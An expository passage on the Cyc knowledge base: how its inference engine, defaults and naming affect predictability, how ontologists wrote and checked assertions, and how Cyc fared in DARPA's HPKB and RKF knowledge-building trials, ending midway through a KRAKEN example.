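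Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps in seconds. With ten rules to try at each step, a hundred steps would mean 10¹⁰⁰ lines of reasoning, so Cyc can't be trying them all. Modules like the one for locations can shorten the path by replacing a dozen steps with one. The control system can also narrow the search. If it keeps only three of the ten rules at each step, a six-step search needs 1,092 rule applications and takes about a tenth of a second.

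But narrowing can lose the answer. Suppose only one line of reasoning leads to it, that line takes six steps, and the control system keeps the right rule 95 percent of the time at each step. Cyc will then find the answer only about 74 percent of the time (0.95 to the sixth power), even though the assertions support it. These numbers are invented, and real questions often have several routes to an answer. Still, someone who has correctly worked out that a conclusion follows from the assertions can't be sure that Cyc will find it.

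When a search fails, the user may just see that there is no answer. It would be a mistake to read this as "false". In the example of the warehouses, Cyc could fail to list one in Ohio for any of these reasons:

- Nobody has recorded where it is.
- The record is in a context that the query can't see.
- The connection takes more steps or more time than the settings allow.
- No module can make the connection.
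- Cyc has found strong arguments on both sides and accepts neither.

Only the first of these is a gap in what Cyc contains. To conclude that the warehouse is not in the United States, Cyc needs an argument, such as a record placing it in Canada and a rule that nothing is wholly in both countries. Lenat and Marcus also distinguish being unable to conclude something from being able to conclude that it is false.

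### Defaults and opposing arguments

Cyc may miss a conclusion. Defaults create another problem, because a conclusion that Cyc reached correctly can stop being correct when someone adds more knowledge.

CycL distinguishes assertions that are true without exception, which it calls monotonically true, from those that are true by default. It has matching values for false assertions, and a fifth value for statements whose truth is unknown. The sum of two integers is a case of the first kind. Here is Cycorp's example of a default, which means that dogs have four legs:

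```
(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)
```

Exceptions to a default can be individual, like a dog that has lost a leg, or systematic, like penguins, which are birds that can't fly. Even rules that look very safe have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus point out that "Each person has a biological mother who is also a person" must have an exception somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

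When defaults conflict, Cyc compares the arguments on each side, as in the case of Maria, the surgeon on the night shift. Each argument can be traced back to assertions that someone entered, with a record of who entered them, when, and in which context. Cyc prefers short arguments and experts' arguments, and Lenat and Marcus add that it also prefers recent arguments to stale ones and constructive arguments to nonconstructive ones. A constructive argument identifies the things it is about. A proof that two of the 367 people in a building share a birthday is nonconstructive if it doesn't identify those two people.

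These preferences can conflict. An expert's old argument may oppose a novice's recent one, and to predict the result a reader must also know which preference takes priority. If neither side wins, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. Cycorp says that for this reason nearly all applications should show several answers, with the arguments for and against each, instead of a single verdict. This makes prediction less important, because a user who sees the arguments can disagree with Cyc's choice, but it helps only with arguments that Cyc has found.

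Long chains of defaults are also less reliable than their individual steps. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, every step of a hundred-step argument will be right only 37 percent of the time, so a person who agrees with every rule in a long argument might still reasonably doubt its conclusion. This isn't an estimate of Cyc's accuracy, because real errors are often related and an opposing argument may expose a bad step.

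### How one assertion can reverse a distant conclusion

Here is an invented set of assertions about a clinic:

1. Appointments normally take place as booked.
2. Tom has an appointment for a vaccination at 9 this morning.
3. The clinic keeps all its vaccine in one fridge, on circuit B.
4. The mains electricity was off from 10 last night until 8 this morning.
5. Devices normally go off when the mains goes off.
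6. A fridge that has been off for ten hours is normally warm inside.
7. Vaccine from a warm fridge is normally unusable.
8. A vaccination appointment normally doesn't take place if the clinic has no usable vaccine.
9. Devices on a circuit with a standby generator normally stay on when the mains goes off.

Suppose someone asks Cyc whether Tom's appointment will take place. Assertions 1 and 2 support yes. The argument for no is longer. Assertions 3, 4 and 5 imply that the fridge was off all night. Assertion 6 then implies that it is warm inside, 7 that the vaccine is unusable, and 8 that the appointment won't take place. If the engine prefers the more specific of two conflicting rules, it answers no, because rule 8 is about vaccination appointments at clinics with no usable vaccine and so is more specific than rule 1.

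Now an electrician updating the records of the building adds one assertion:

10. Circuit B has a standby generator.

Rule 9 now applies to the fridge and is more specific than rule 5, so the fridge stayed on. There is no longer any reason to think that it is warm or that the vaccine is unusable, and rule 8 doesn't apply. Only the argument from 1 and 2 is left, so the answer is yes.

The new assertion is true, useful and easy to read, and it doesn't mention Tom, appointments or vaccines. The electrician had no reason to think it would affect a patient. Another true assertion, that the generator was out of fuel, could reverse the answer again if the knowledge base had a rule about empty generators.

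The answer also depends on the engine's settings. If the engine prefers short arguments to long ones, the first nine assertions lead it to answer yes both before and after the electrician's change, because the argument for yes applies one rule and the argument for no applies four. If it still prefers specific rules but can apply only three in a row, it finds the argument for yes but not the argument for no, and concludes that the appointment is going ahead. The limit leads to a wrong answer here instead of no answer, because a conclusion that holds by default stands until an argument defeats it, and the search stops before finding that argument.

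### How suggestive names mislead

People can usually work out what the clinic's assertions imply because they know about fridges and vaccines. The engine has only what people have entered. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND, both readers and the programmer may believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

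To apply his test to a small example, suppose a knowledge base has a symbol called Bird, and the only assertions about it are that birds are animals, that birds normally fly, and that penguins are birds that don't fly. If we rename Bird as C204 and Penguin as C311, the assertions become "C204s are animals", "C204s normally fly" and "C311s are C204s that don't fly". These would be just as true if C204 meant insect and C311 meant flea. A reader who saw the original names would expect the engine to conclude that birds have feathers and lay eggs, but it can't conclude either, because what it does with the symbol depends only on the assertions and the modules that process them.

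Names can mislead even when the assertions are complete. In the example from the first step, Lenat and Marcus write `daughter(p, d)` to mean that d is the daughter of p, but `parent(x, y)` to mean that x is the parent of y. The person the relation is named for comes second in `daughter` and first in `parent`. Both orders are natural, but someone who learned the order from `daughter` and applied it to `parent` would swap parent and child. If they did this when writing the rule that a person's daughter is one of their children, the engine would treat the girl as the parent. It would then have no argument that the person watching was smiling, and nothing would trigger an error.

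Spelling illustrates the same point. Cycorp's white paper prints an assertion about pressure in pipes that begins:

```
(causes FliuidFlow-Translation Pipe-GenericConduit ...
```

A person can easily read the misspelled term as "fluid flow." The term also works for the engine if every other assertion about the concept spells it the same way. Otherwise, the engine treats it as a different concept, about which Cyc contains almost no information. The full assertion also lists seven items after or inside `causes`, and a reader can't tell from the English words what each position means without looking up how the relation works.

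The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith responded to Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper on the thresholds of knowledge in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that what a representation means depends partly on how a system uses it, and that their approach treated meaning as independent of use. On Smith's view, a person can't learn what Bird means in Cyc from even a complete list of assertions about it, because the list leaves out how the system uses them.

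Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that researchers understood intelligence too poorly to settle such matters by argument, and should build programs and see what they did. That is a reasonable way to judge whether Cyc's knowledge is useful. If Cyc answers many questions about birds correctly, its symbol for birds serves many of the purposes that a concept of birds should. But even a thousand correct answers don't show a reader whether the next thing they expect from the symbol's name will match what the engine concludes.

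Scale helps here because every assertion about feathers, eggs or nests rules out some of the other things that Bird could stand for, such as fleas. In the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat compared understanding to solid ground with more ground beneath it, so that a person can keep asking why and get answers for many layers. A symbol with many layers of assertions will meet a reader's expectations more often than one with three, but it also has more assertions that might affect any given conclusion, as with the generator. So as Cyc grows, its names become better guides to what it contains, while the effects of a single new assertion may become harder to foresee.

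### Which predictions the design allows

Cyc's design makes some answers easy to predict. If someone asks about a short chain of locations, every link is a recorded fact, and the module for such chains is correct, the answer should be the one any careful reader would give. More generally, if none of the rules involved has exceptions, limits on the search can only make Cyc miss answers. A person who can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the assertions can then predict that Cyc won't reach it, without knowing anything about the modules.

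Defaults remove that protection, because if a search misses a counterargument, Cyc can accept a conclusion that it would have rejected after a longer search. Since nearly all of Cyc's rules are defaults, the safe predictions cover only a small part of what makes Cyc interesting. To predict the rest, a person would need to know which relevant assertions are present and which are missing, which arguments Cyc prefers over others, and how far the engine will search.

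Cyc could still be quite predictable in practice if most of the queries that people actually ask have short answers and few exceptions. One could measure how predictable it is by giving ontologists a set of real queries and asking them to write down "yes", "no" or "no answer" for each before it is run. The testers should then change the time limit or add a few assertions on other subjects, and ask the ontologists which answers will change.

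## How trained staff wrote, checked and corrected the assertions

The ontologists have the best chance of predicting Cyc's answers, because they wrote its assertions. But dozens of them worked on the same knowledge base, and each depended on assertions that others had written, so their daily work was a test of how readable the assertions were. Nearly everything known about this work comes from Lenat and Cycorp, who published many examples but very few error rates.

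### Who the ontologists were

Lenat coined the title "ontological engineer" in the mid-1980s. He thought the old name, "knowledge enterer", sounded belittling, and the builders of expert systems were already using "knowledge engineer". In 1995 he and his colleagues still wrote of "keeping dozens of knowledge enterers from losing their focus".

The staff included many people with doctorates in philosophy, as well as botanists, chemists and theologians. Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what ordinary people believe about plants, including things a botanist would call wrong, such as that a banana isn't a berry. So he didn't hire the botanists mainly for their knowledge of botany.

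Cycorp has published little about how it trained its ontologists. By 2002 it had an internal manual, the *Ontological Engineer's Handbook*, which explained CycL and the layout of the knowledge base. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper written at Cycorp, says ontologists had to become good at translating between English and CycL, and calls entering facts this way time-consuming and tedious.

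### From a sentence to a rule

The team often began with an ordinary sentence and asked what a reader must already know to understand it. One early example was a pair of sentences, "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To explain why Wellington would mourn an enemy, they had to write down something about death, war and respect. Lenat recalled that they covered perhaps 150 feet of wall with paper and filled it with notes, circles and arrows.

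Panton and colleagues use the sentence "President Abraham Lincoln was assassinated" as an example. Someone who understands it can say whether Lincoln was President two months later, whether he was alive 300 years earlier, and whether anyone can assassinate a chair.

The ontologist then has to decide how general to make the knowledge behind each answer. "Lincoln was not President after his death" answers only one question. "A president has to be alive" covers every president, and "a person can hold a job only while alive" also covers surgeons and bus drivers. The widest version saves the most work but is also the most likely to have exceptions. For example, North Korea named Kim Il Sung its eternal president four years after he died. The ontologist would therefore probably enter the widest version as a default.

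An assertion also needs a context. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied ResearchCyc, reported in 2010 that choosing a context could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes. Finally, the ontologist can run the original questions as queries. If Cyc can't infer that Lincoln was no longer President, the rule may be wrong, or it may be in a context that the query can't access.

Such a test shows that the new rule works for the questions its writer thought of, but not whether a colleague would read the rule the same way.

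### "John gave Mary a book"

A short sentence can force several choices on the writer. With invented names, the most obvious translation is:

```
(gave John Mary Book1)
```

This is easy to read, but `gave` takes exactly three arguments, so there is nowhere to put the date, the place or the reason. Adding a fourth argument for the date would mean changing every existing assertion that uses `gave`, and somebody would soon want a fifth. Cyc's usual solution, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is to treat the event as a thing in its own right:

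```
(isa Giving1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving1 John)
(recipient Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
```

Anyone can now add that Giving1 happened in a library last August without changing the existing assertions. However, a reader has to put four assertions together to recover one sentence.

Both versions are correct, but they don't work together automatically. If a colleague writes the rule "if X gave Y something, Y is normally grateful" using `gave`, the rule won't apply to the four assertions about Giving1. Cyc would need another rule to connect them:

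```
(implies
  (and (isa ?E GivingEvent)
       (giver ?E ?X)
       (recipient ?E ?Y)
       (objectGiven ?E ?Z))
  (gave ?X ?Y ?Z))
```

One vocabulary may represent an action as a relation, while another represents it as an event with roles. In *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc*, Reed and Lenat (2002) list this among the complex differences they met when connecting other organisations' vocabularies to Cyc's. Two people working inside Cyc could create the same mismatch.

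A writer who chooses to use events must still decide whether this one was a gift or a loan. If Cyc has a broader collection for any transfer of possession, the rule that the recipient ends up with the object belongs there, so that it also covers selling and inheriting. "Book1" could be a particular copy or the text printed in it. If John gave Mary a copy of a novel she had already read, both are involved, so they need separate terms.

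Writers also have to guess the names of the roles. In Panton and colleagues' examples, `performedBy` links the person who eats to the event, but `bodilyDoer` links Bill Clinton to his sleeping, presumably because eating is deliberate. A writer who doesn't know this could easily use `performedBy` for sleeping, and a query that uses `bodilyDoer` might then miss the answer.

A second ontologist might also record the same gift as Giving2. Unless somebody states that Giving1 and Giving2 are the same event, Cyc can't determine whether John gave Mary the book once or twice.

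### How long an assertion took

In a 2022 history of the project, Lenat estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including working out what to say, debugging and testing. Dividing the published totals for the whole project gives very different figures. The times below assume 2,000 working hours a year.

| Date | Basis | Per assertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published in 2022 | Lenat's estimate for one rule | 80 minutes |
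| 1995 | 100 person-years, 1 million assertions | 12 minutes |
| 2001–02 | $60 million, 1.5 million assertions | $40 |
| About 2022 | 2,000 person-years, 30 million assertions | 8 minutes |
| About 2022 | $200 million, 30 million assertions | $6.70 |

The gap between 80 minutes and 12 exists partly because most assertions are simpler than rules. "Surgeons are doctors", for example, needs only two terms and a link between them. The 1995 total also includes knowledge that staff had already worked out in the old notation and re-entered in CycL.

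Imports also lower the average. Reed and Lenat describe adding more than 5,900 facts from the CIA World Factbook, a reference work on the world's countries. Once someone had found the Cyc relation that matched "highest point", adding each country's figure took little thought. They also matched 3,418 government codes for foreign countries and their subdivisions to Cyc terms, and created terms for missing places.

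The dollar figures also include software, offices and customer projects, so the fall from $40 to $6.70 is weak evidence that ontologists got faster. Working time improved by only about a third from 1995 to 2022, even with the imports. This is disappointing for a project that expected each new entry to become easier as the base grew, though by 2022 a smaller share of the staff's time may have gone into writing assertions.

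At 80 minutes each, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the reported total. So staff can't have given most of the assertions the attention that Lenat described for a rule. Reed and Lenat counted "over 1M" hand-crafted assertions in 2002, about as many as in 1995. Much of the later growth therefore probably came from other sources, and people may not have understood those assertions as well as the hand-written ones, or may have understood them better.

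### What the software checked

Cyc's relations have type constraints, which specify what kind of thing can fill each argument. In the gift example, `giver` could require an event first and a person or organisation second. Cyc can then reject an assertion in which a writer has swapped John and the book, because a book can't be a giver, but the check would miss a swap of John and Mary, because both are people.

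The constraints also let writers leave out conditions. Reed and Lenat give a rule about software diagrams that omits three conditions on what its variables stand for, because the constraints on one relation already imply them. The omission shortens the rule, but a reader who hasn't looked up the relation won't see when the rule applies.

Another check uses disjointness, the knowledge that two collections have no members in common. At a workshop for US Army intelligence, the team fed Cyc the output of a program that had pulled names out of documents. When that output would have made "Algerian" a place, Cyc rejected it, because it understood the word as a person from Algeria. The justification, here rearranged, starts from both ends:

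```
Person → Primate → Eutheria → Mammal → Homeotherm
       → Animal → EukaryoticOrganism → Organism-Whole
       → BiologicalLivingObject

IndependentCountry → Country → GeopoliticalEntity
       → Organization → Artifact-Generic
```

Each arrow means that the first collection is contained in the second. Under a thirteenth assertion, living objects and artifacts are disjoint, so no person is a country. Each link is readable and the conclusion is obviously right, but few people would guess that the argument depends on classing a country as an artifact, alongside chairs and hammers. If an ontologist later decided that organisations aren't artifacts, this argument would fail, and Cyc would need another to catch the same mistake.

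Other mistakes pass the constraint checks. The same process reduced the phrase "car full of explosives" to just a car, which violates no constraint. The paper acknowledges that imports from text are imprecise and will probably capture only part of the meaning. It also prints a result that looks wrong. One assertion makes Northern Africa a geographical region, and the next uses `isa` to make a location an instance of Northern Africa, as though Northern Africa were a collection of places. A type constraint on `isa` should reject this. The mistake may be in the paper rather than in Cyc, though Cycorp's own staff wrote the paper.

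By 2006 Cycorp had an interface that displayed facts in editable English, with a green light beside each one that raised no consistency issue. It also recorded which document a fact came from and who had interpreted the document. A false date of birth can get a green light if it conflicts with nothing else, but a person can use the record of sources to check it. CycL can express such records as ordinary assertions, for example that Lenat entered a particular rule on 2 March 1986.

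### Names, comments and rulings

Cyc keeps all its terms in a single namespace, so no two concepts can share a name. Writers add suffixes to distinguish similar concepts, as in `Ireland-TheNation` and `Ireland-TheIsland`. However, ontologists can still give the same concept different names. If one creates `TheGovernmentOfSudan` and another uses `(GovernmentFn Sudan)`, each term will have only some of the relevant assertions.

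Functions like `GovernmentFn` reduce the number of duplicates, since everyone who knows the function will build the same term. Software can easily find two identical assertions, but finding two terms with the same meaning usually takes someone who understands both. Lenat and colleagues explained that they didn't worry about an occasional repeat because their aim was to build Cyc quickly.

Written comments helped people choose the right term. According to OpenCyc's comment on `#$Philosopher`, the term covers anyone who habitually thinks about philosophical matters, and many philosophers, past and present, have not been academics or professionals. A reader who had only the name might take it for an occupation. But comments can't remove all doubt. Cycorp's *Welcome to the Upper Cyc® Ontology* (1997), which introduced a public release of about 3,000 general terms, explains that writers situate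 a new term by relating it to others rather than by defining it fully, and that most terms worth having, such as "white collar worker", "will never be precisely defined". Cycorp also asked readers to report any comment they found unintelligible.

Cyc could also generate English from an assertion. In an example from Panton and colleagues, `(hasDiet Termite Wood)` becomes "Termites typically eat wood." The word "typically" comes from a template that someone wrote for `hasDiet`, not from the assertion, so anyone who checks the English also relies on the template's author. The system offered two styles, one short but possibly ambiguous and the other more precise but stilted, so staff could not get English that was both easy to read and exact.

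When staff disagreed, Lenat could decide. A person who worked briefly on Cyc recalled that when botanists couldn't agree on how to represent something, they took the question to him and he chose. Having one judge makes decisions more consistent, but later readers have to learn what he decided, and they can't learn why unless somebody wrote down his reasons.

### Attempts to automate the work

In 2007 Matthew Taylor and colleagues, including staff at Cycorp, used standard machine-learning methods to predict which context a new assertion belonged in. This could save several minutes per assertion. But such a program learns from the ontologists' earlier placements, so its accuracy measures how well it imitates them. If they often chose contexts that were too general, a program with a perfect score would do the same.

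Cycorp also asked the public to check facts. In its online game FACTory, launched in 2005, players marked statements as true, false or senseless, or said they didn't know. The game scored each answer by comparing it with the majority's. Lenat said some people played for 50 hours a month, which worried him.

The "senseless" answers could have shown how often Cyc's generated English failed to make sense to people who knew nothing about CycL. Cycorp doesn't seem to have published how many answers it collected or how many statements the players rejected.

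A larger effort failed because the links were too hard to maintain. A commercial sponsor paid Cycorp to link Cyc to the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites with over 400,000 categories. Staff guided by software linked more than 10,000 categories. But the catalogue's editors kept reorganising it, which caused categories to lose their identifying codes. Reed and Lenat report that the growing burden of repairing links "ultimately proved insurmountable", so they removed the links. Links to WordNet, a dictionary database that also changed its codes, survived because its makers supplied a program for matching old codes to new ones.

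### Rebuilding the foundations

The team changed some of Cyc's basic design after people had already written many assertions. It introduced contexts, replaced frames with CycL, and stopped giving each assertion a number for how likely it was to be true. Nobody knew these numbers precisely, so writers could end up using the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outrank another.

Any two numbers can be compared, so someone who gives a rule a likelihood of 0.99982 implicitly ranks it against every other rule in the base, including hundreds of thousands they have never read. This might work with a single author, but Lenat and colleagues judged that it became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers. They replaced the numbers with defaults and explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another. This made the base easier to read, because a reader can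 understand such a statement by looking at just two assertions.

Around 1990, staff entered the old knowledge again in CycL, which gave them a reason to reread a large part of the base. This was an unusually good opportunity to count how many assertions were wrong, duplicated or no longer intelligible. The published accounts describe the improvements to the language but include no such count.

The team also learned that the most general categories mattered less than it had expected. Lenat admitted that they had wasted quite a bit of time trying to get the top of the ontology right. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, he saw the ontology of the Japanese Electronic Dictionary Research project, which first divided things into those with souls and those without. Large trees had souls and small trees didn't, so the project had to state separately for each that they need water and sunlight. Lenat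 concluded that a poor choice at the top makes a knowledge base longer but doesn't ruin it.

Reed and Lenat similarly found that most of the work of connecting new vocabularies happened in the middle and lower parts of the ontology. Revisions were most common at the bottom, less common in the middle and rarest at the top. Reed and Lenat noted that this applies only to a project that already has a large ontology, because if only the top exists, new terms have to attach there.

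General categories still matter for checking. The argument that no person is a country relied on the division between living objects and artifacts, which is far more general than either term. The 3,000 terms that Cycorp released in 1997 were a few percent of the total and came from the most general levels. A reader could study all of them and still not know the vocabulary ontologists used for most of their work.

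It was also not obvious in advance which general terms would be useful. Cycorp reports dropping `#$CompletelyTangibleObject` and `#$transfersThrough`, which had seemed promising. "Uglier" terms lasted, including `#$SkolemFunction`, the collection of functions that replace "there exists", like ManagerOf in the warehouse example. So the terms that worked were not always the ones a newcomer would find natural.

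### How errors came to light

In the best-known error, reported by the journalist Clive Thompson in 2001, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Staff had correctly entered that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but Cyc applied this to the statue as well as to its material. Nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape, which would have blocked the conclusion.

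In 1991, *Scientific American* mentioned another case, in which Cyc concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat. Cyc had generalised from the people it had information about, who were his friends.

People could recognise both errors because the conclusions were absurd. Rereading the assertions about bronze would probably not have revealed the problem, since they were correct and another assertion was missing. Staff could work backwards from a bad conclusion to its cause, which is good evidence that the people who built Cyc could trace its reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that they knew what the knowledge base contained, because they learned of the gap only when Cyc reached an absurd conclusion.

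A mistake with plausible consequences is harder to notice. Reed and Lenat print some of the facts about Ireland that staff entered in 1998. The one on military spending includes the year 1997, but the one giving 225 kilometres of gas pipeline includes no year. Unless its context supplies a date, the pipeline assertion will become false when Ireland builds another gas pipeline, though it will still satisfy every type constraint and readers will still understand it. To find errors like this, someone would have to check a random sample of assertions against outside sources, and neither Lenat nor Cycorp appears to have published the results of such a check.

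## Trials in which subject experts extended Cyc

In two programmes funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, outsiders set tasks for people extending Cyc and graded the results. High-Performance Knowledge Bases (HPKB), in the late 1990s, tested how quickly trained engineers could build a large knowledge base and adapt it to new questions. Rapid Knowledge Formation (RKF), which followed, tested whether subject-matter experts with no training in logic could build one themselves.

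### Questions about a crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA budgeted $34 million for HPKB. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes its first year of tests, in which two large teams competed. Teknowledge, a software company, led a team that included Cycorp and built its system on Cyc. At the time Cyc had slightly under a million assertions, fewer than 2 percent of them simple facts about named things. The other team, led by the contractor SAIC, connected several smaller knowledge bases and theorem provers, though it started from the most general part of Cyc's ontology.

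In the main test, the systems had to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about an invented conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that ends with the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. One sample question was what risks Iran would face if it closed the strait. The model answer included economic sanctions and a limited military response, and cited sources such as the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

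A separate contractor, IET, turned these questions into templates with interchangeable countries, actions and times. The templates could produce billions of questions, so a team couldn't prepare an answer to each one. To prepare for this one fictional crisis, the Teknowledge team added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc, equal to about 8 percent of the whole knowledge base. Collaborators and automated processes supplied some of these additions.

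### How the graders scored the answers

Staff at IET and specialists at another contractor, Pacific Sierra Research, graded more than 1,500 answers. They gave each answer up to three points on each of four official criteria: whether it was correct, how well the system explained it, how good its cited sources were, and how well the system represented the question in logic.

The tests took about a month. The systems answered a batch of about 110 questions, and the teams then had four days to make repairs before the systems tried the same questions again. Next, the organisers gave the systems a new batch of similar questions to check whether the repairs helped only with the questions that had failed. They then changed the story, released some new information about it, and repeated the cycle.

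| Batch | What was different | Teknowledge: fully correct | SAIC: fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample questions | Teams had seen them long before | nearly 80% | nearly 70% |
| A | New questions | about 60% | about 60% |
| A, repeated | Four days of repairs | about 70% | about 70% |
| B | New questions similar to A | about 60% | about 60% |
| C, C repeated, and D | The same cycle after the story changed | about 10 points above SAIC | – |

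These percentages cover only the questions each system answered. Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's in every batch and did better overall.

Both teams' total scores rose after each repair period, and Cohen and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to the new questions in batches B and D. However, the share of fully correct answers fell back to about 60 percent in batch B, so the total for B must have been higher than for the first attempt at A for another reason, such as more questions answered or better explanations.

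The results are good evidence that trained engineers could find and fill gaps in a large knowledge base within days of seeing which questions failed, but much weaker evidence that they knew about the gaps beforehand. The graders could have tested this by asking each team to predict which questions its system would fail, but the scoring rules didn't include such predictions.

The Teknowledge scores also depended partly on people who could read CycL. The system translated all the English questions automatically, but in later batches the team allowed itself to edit the translations slightly.

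Cohen and colleagues also looked at the lowest of each answer's four scores, because a potential user might reject a system that failed on any one of them. An answer with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 averages 2.5, but its lowest score is 1. Neither system did well by this standard. For one system on one batch, about 70 percent of answers were fully correct, but only about 20 percent had full scores on all four criteria. A correct answer can therefore be hard to trace, although the lowest score alone doesn't show whether the problem was the explanation, the sources or the representation of the question.

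### How to get around a bombed bridge

Another HPKB test concerned bombed bridges and blocked tunnels. Given the damage, the terrain and the enemy's equipment, a system had to work out how the enemy could repair or bypass the obstacle and how long this would take. Of the four groups that entered systems, Teknowledge and a group at the University of Edinburgh built theirs in Cyc.

Cyc's general knowledge saved some work. The Teknowledge team wrote a single rule that you must have control over something to use it as a device. This rule covered clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, clearing mines with a plough, and cutting into a riverbank with a bulldozer, because Cyc already classed all three as `IntrinsicStateChangeEvent`. But a reader has to know about that class to see what the rule covers, and anyone who edits the rule for bulldozers will also change the plans for clearing mines.

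The graders judged two systems, from George Mason University and the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California, to be working at an expert's level. The Cyc systems did less well. Edinburgh's attempted few problems but solved them quite correctly, and Teknowledge's attempted more with less consistent results. The comparison is rough because groups could choose which problems to attempt, and only ISI attempted them all. Still, the Cyc team's advantage on broad questions about international relations didn't carry over to detailed military engineering.

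The groups also disagreed about whether a knowledge base becomes harder to keep correct as it grows. George Mason's grew from 11,841 to 20,324 simple statements in two weeks. The share of problems it could handle rose from about half to about 80 percent, and its answers were almost as accurate as before. ISI's group thought this couldn't continue, because the parts of a knowledge base interact more as it covers more. For example, adding knowledge about clearing mines changes how one should think about fording a river. The group, which had just built such a system, though not in Cyc, warned that because of these interactions, hurried changes might make a system worse. The standby generator that reversed a conclusion about a patient's appointment is an example of the same problem.

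Subject experts helped build knowledge bases in HPKB. At George Mason, an expert helped by an engineer taught the system from worked examples and explained why each step was appropriate. In another HPKB study, Kim and Gil (2000) had subject experts extend a knowledge base with ISI's editing tools. But nobody in the programme had yet asked subject experts to add knowledge directly to Cyc on a large scale.

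### How much of Cyc other engineers reused

HPKB was also supposed to show that engineers can build a knowledge base faster if they start from someone else's. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, proposed measuring the rate of reuse as k/n, where n is the number of terms a task needs and k is the number of those terms already in an existing knowledge base.

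Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, applied the measure at SRI International, a research institute on the SAIC team. SRI started from an upper ontology of about 3,000 general terms, derived mainly from Cyc. To represent the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?", its engineers took these four terms from the upper ontology:

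- `performed-by`, for who did something
- `device-used`, for what they did it with
- `later-than` and `start-of`, for when

They had to create terms for ballistic missiles and for Iran after the Shah. If we count only these six terms, four were reused (k = 4, n = 6), a reuse rate of 67 percent.

The reuse rate for SRI's whole knowledge base was much lower. Chaudhri and colleagues put it at about 15 percent from the upper ontology, 35 percent from the knowledge base at the end of the first year, and 80 percent from the version just before the final tests. Reuse from the upper ontology depended heavily on the topic. The ontology had every term SRI needed for time and for paths such as pipelines, but for space it had `borders-with` and lacked "eastern" and "western".

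These figures are only indirect evidence about understanding. The reuse rate can be low because the knowledge base lacks a needed term, or because an engineer didn't find the term or didn't like it. The SRI team reported that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, often with no benefit to the system. The measure also counts a term as reused even if the engineer misread it, as long as it appears in the new knowledge base.

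In the first year, SRI took only term names and their written comments from the upper ontology, so it risked misreading the terms. An engineer who reuses a term this way gets the English description without the assertions that determine how an inference engine will use it.

### Working with a small part of the ontology

In the second year SRI extracted larger pieces of the upper ontology, which it called slices. An engineer first chose the terms the task needed. A program then added the broader classes above each chosen class and the kinds of things each chosen relation accepts. It repeated this for everything it added until there was nothing left to add. The final slice had 2,544 of the ontology's 16,434 statements.

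Chaudhri and colleagues state as a theorem that such a slice supports every inference about the chosen terms that the full ontology supports. If so, an engineer can safely ignore the other 85 percent and doesn't have to agree with it. This is one of the best arguments that people can work with a very large ontology, since they don't need to read all of it if software can prove that the rest is irrelevant to their task.

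The argument doesn't yet extend to all of Cyc. The upper ontology that DARPA's contractors received had classes and relations but no if-then rules, and SRI left the slicing of rules to future work. A rule can connect topics far apart in the class hierarchy. In the clinic example, a slice for vaccination appointments would have to include rules about fridges, electrical circuits and generators, and each of these could bring in more rules. The slice might still be much smaller than the whole, but nobody in the programme showed that it was.

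### A short form that stands for a long rule

SRI also looked for ways to let people without training in logic add knowledge. Many of the crisis questions asked what interests lead countries to take certain actions. An analyst could add the relevant knowledge by filling in a single line:

```
(action-interest-interaction
   deterring-global-threats imposing-sanctions country)
```

This means roughly that imposing sanctions may serve a country's interest in deterring global threats. Software then expanded such lines into full rules. Once the engineers had checked one example of a pattern, they did not need to debug others of the same kind. In one group of ten sample questions, six fitted the pattern and the other four needed different treatment.

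The short form is easy to read, but the expanded rule can mean something else. Chaudhri and colleagues print one such rule, which links attacks to the interest in deterring aggression. They presumably meant that a country with this interest may decide to attack. But the rule literally means that if attacking may serve the interest, the country attacks every country, including itself. This may have been harmless in a test that covered only what an interest typically leads to. But the rule would be badly wrong if another engineer reused it to predict wars, and the analyst who filled in the line would have had no way to tell.

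### Adding knowledge to Cyc through KRAKEN

RKF, which followed these experiments, aimed to let people untrained in artificial intelligence build knowledge bases "efficiently and accurately", according to UT Austin's *Rapid Knowledge Formation*. Cycorp contributed KRAKEN, a set of tools it developed between June 2000 and February 2004. Its final report on the work, *KRAKEN* (Matthews 2004), expands the name as "Knowledge-Rich Acquisition of Knowledge from Experts who are Non-logicians".

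Here is an invented session to show how the main tools fit together. Suppose a biologist wants to add that ribosomes build proteins.

1. She types this in English, and the software looks for matching terms in Cyc. If there is no term for ribosomes, she creates one. The Dictionary Assistant helps her specify which English words refer to it.
2. The verb "build" could refer to building a house, a career or a molecule, so the software asks what she means. The Precision Suggestor offers a more specific term, such as one for protein synthesis.
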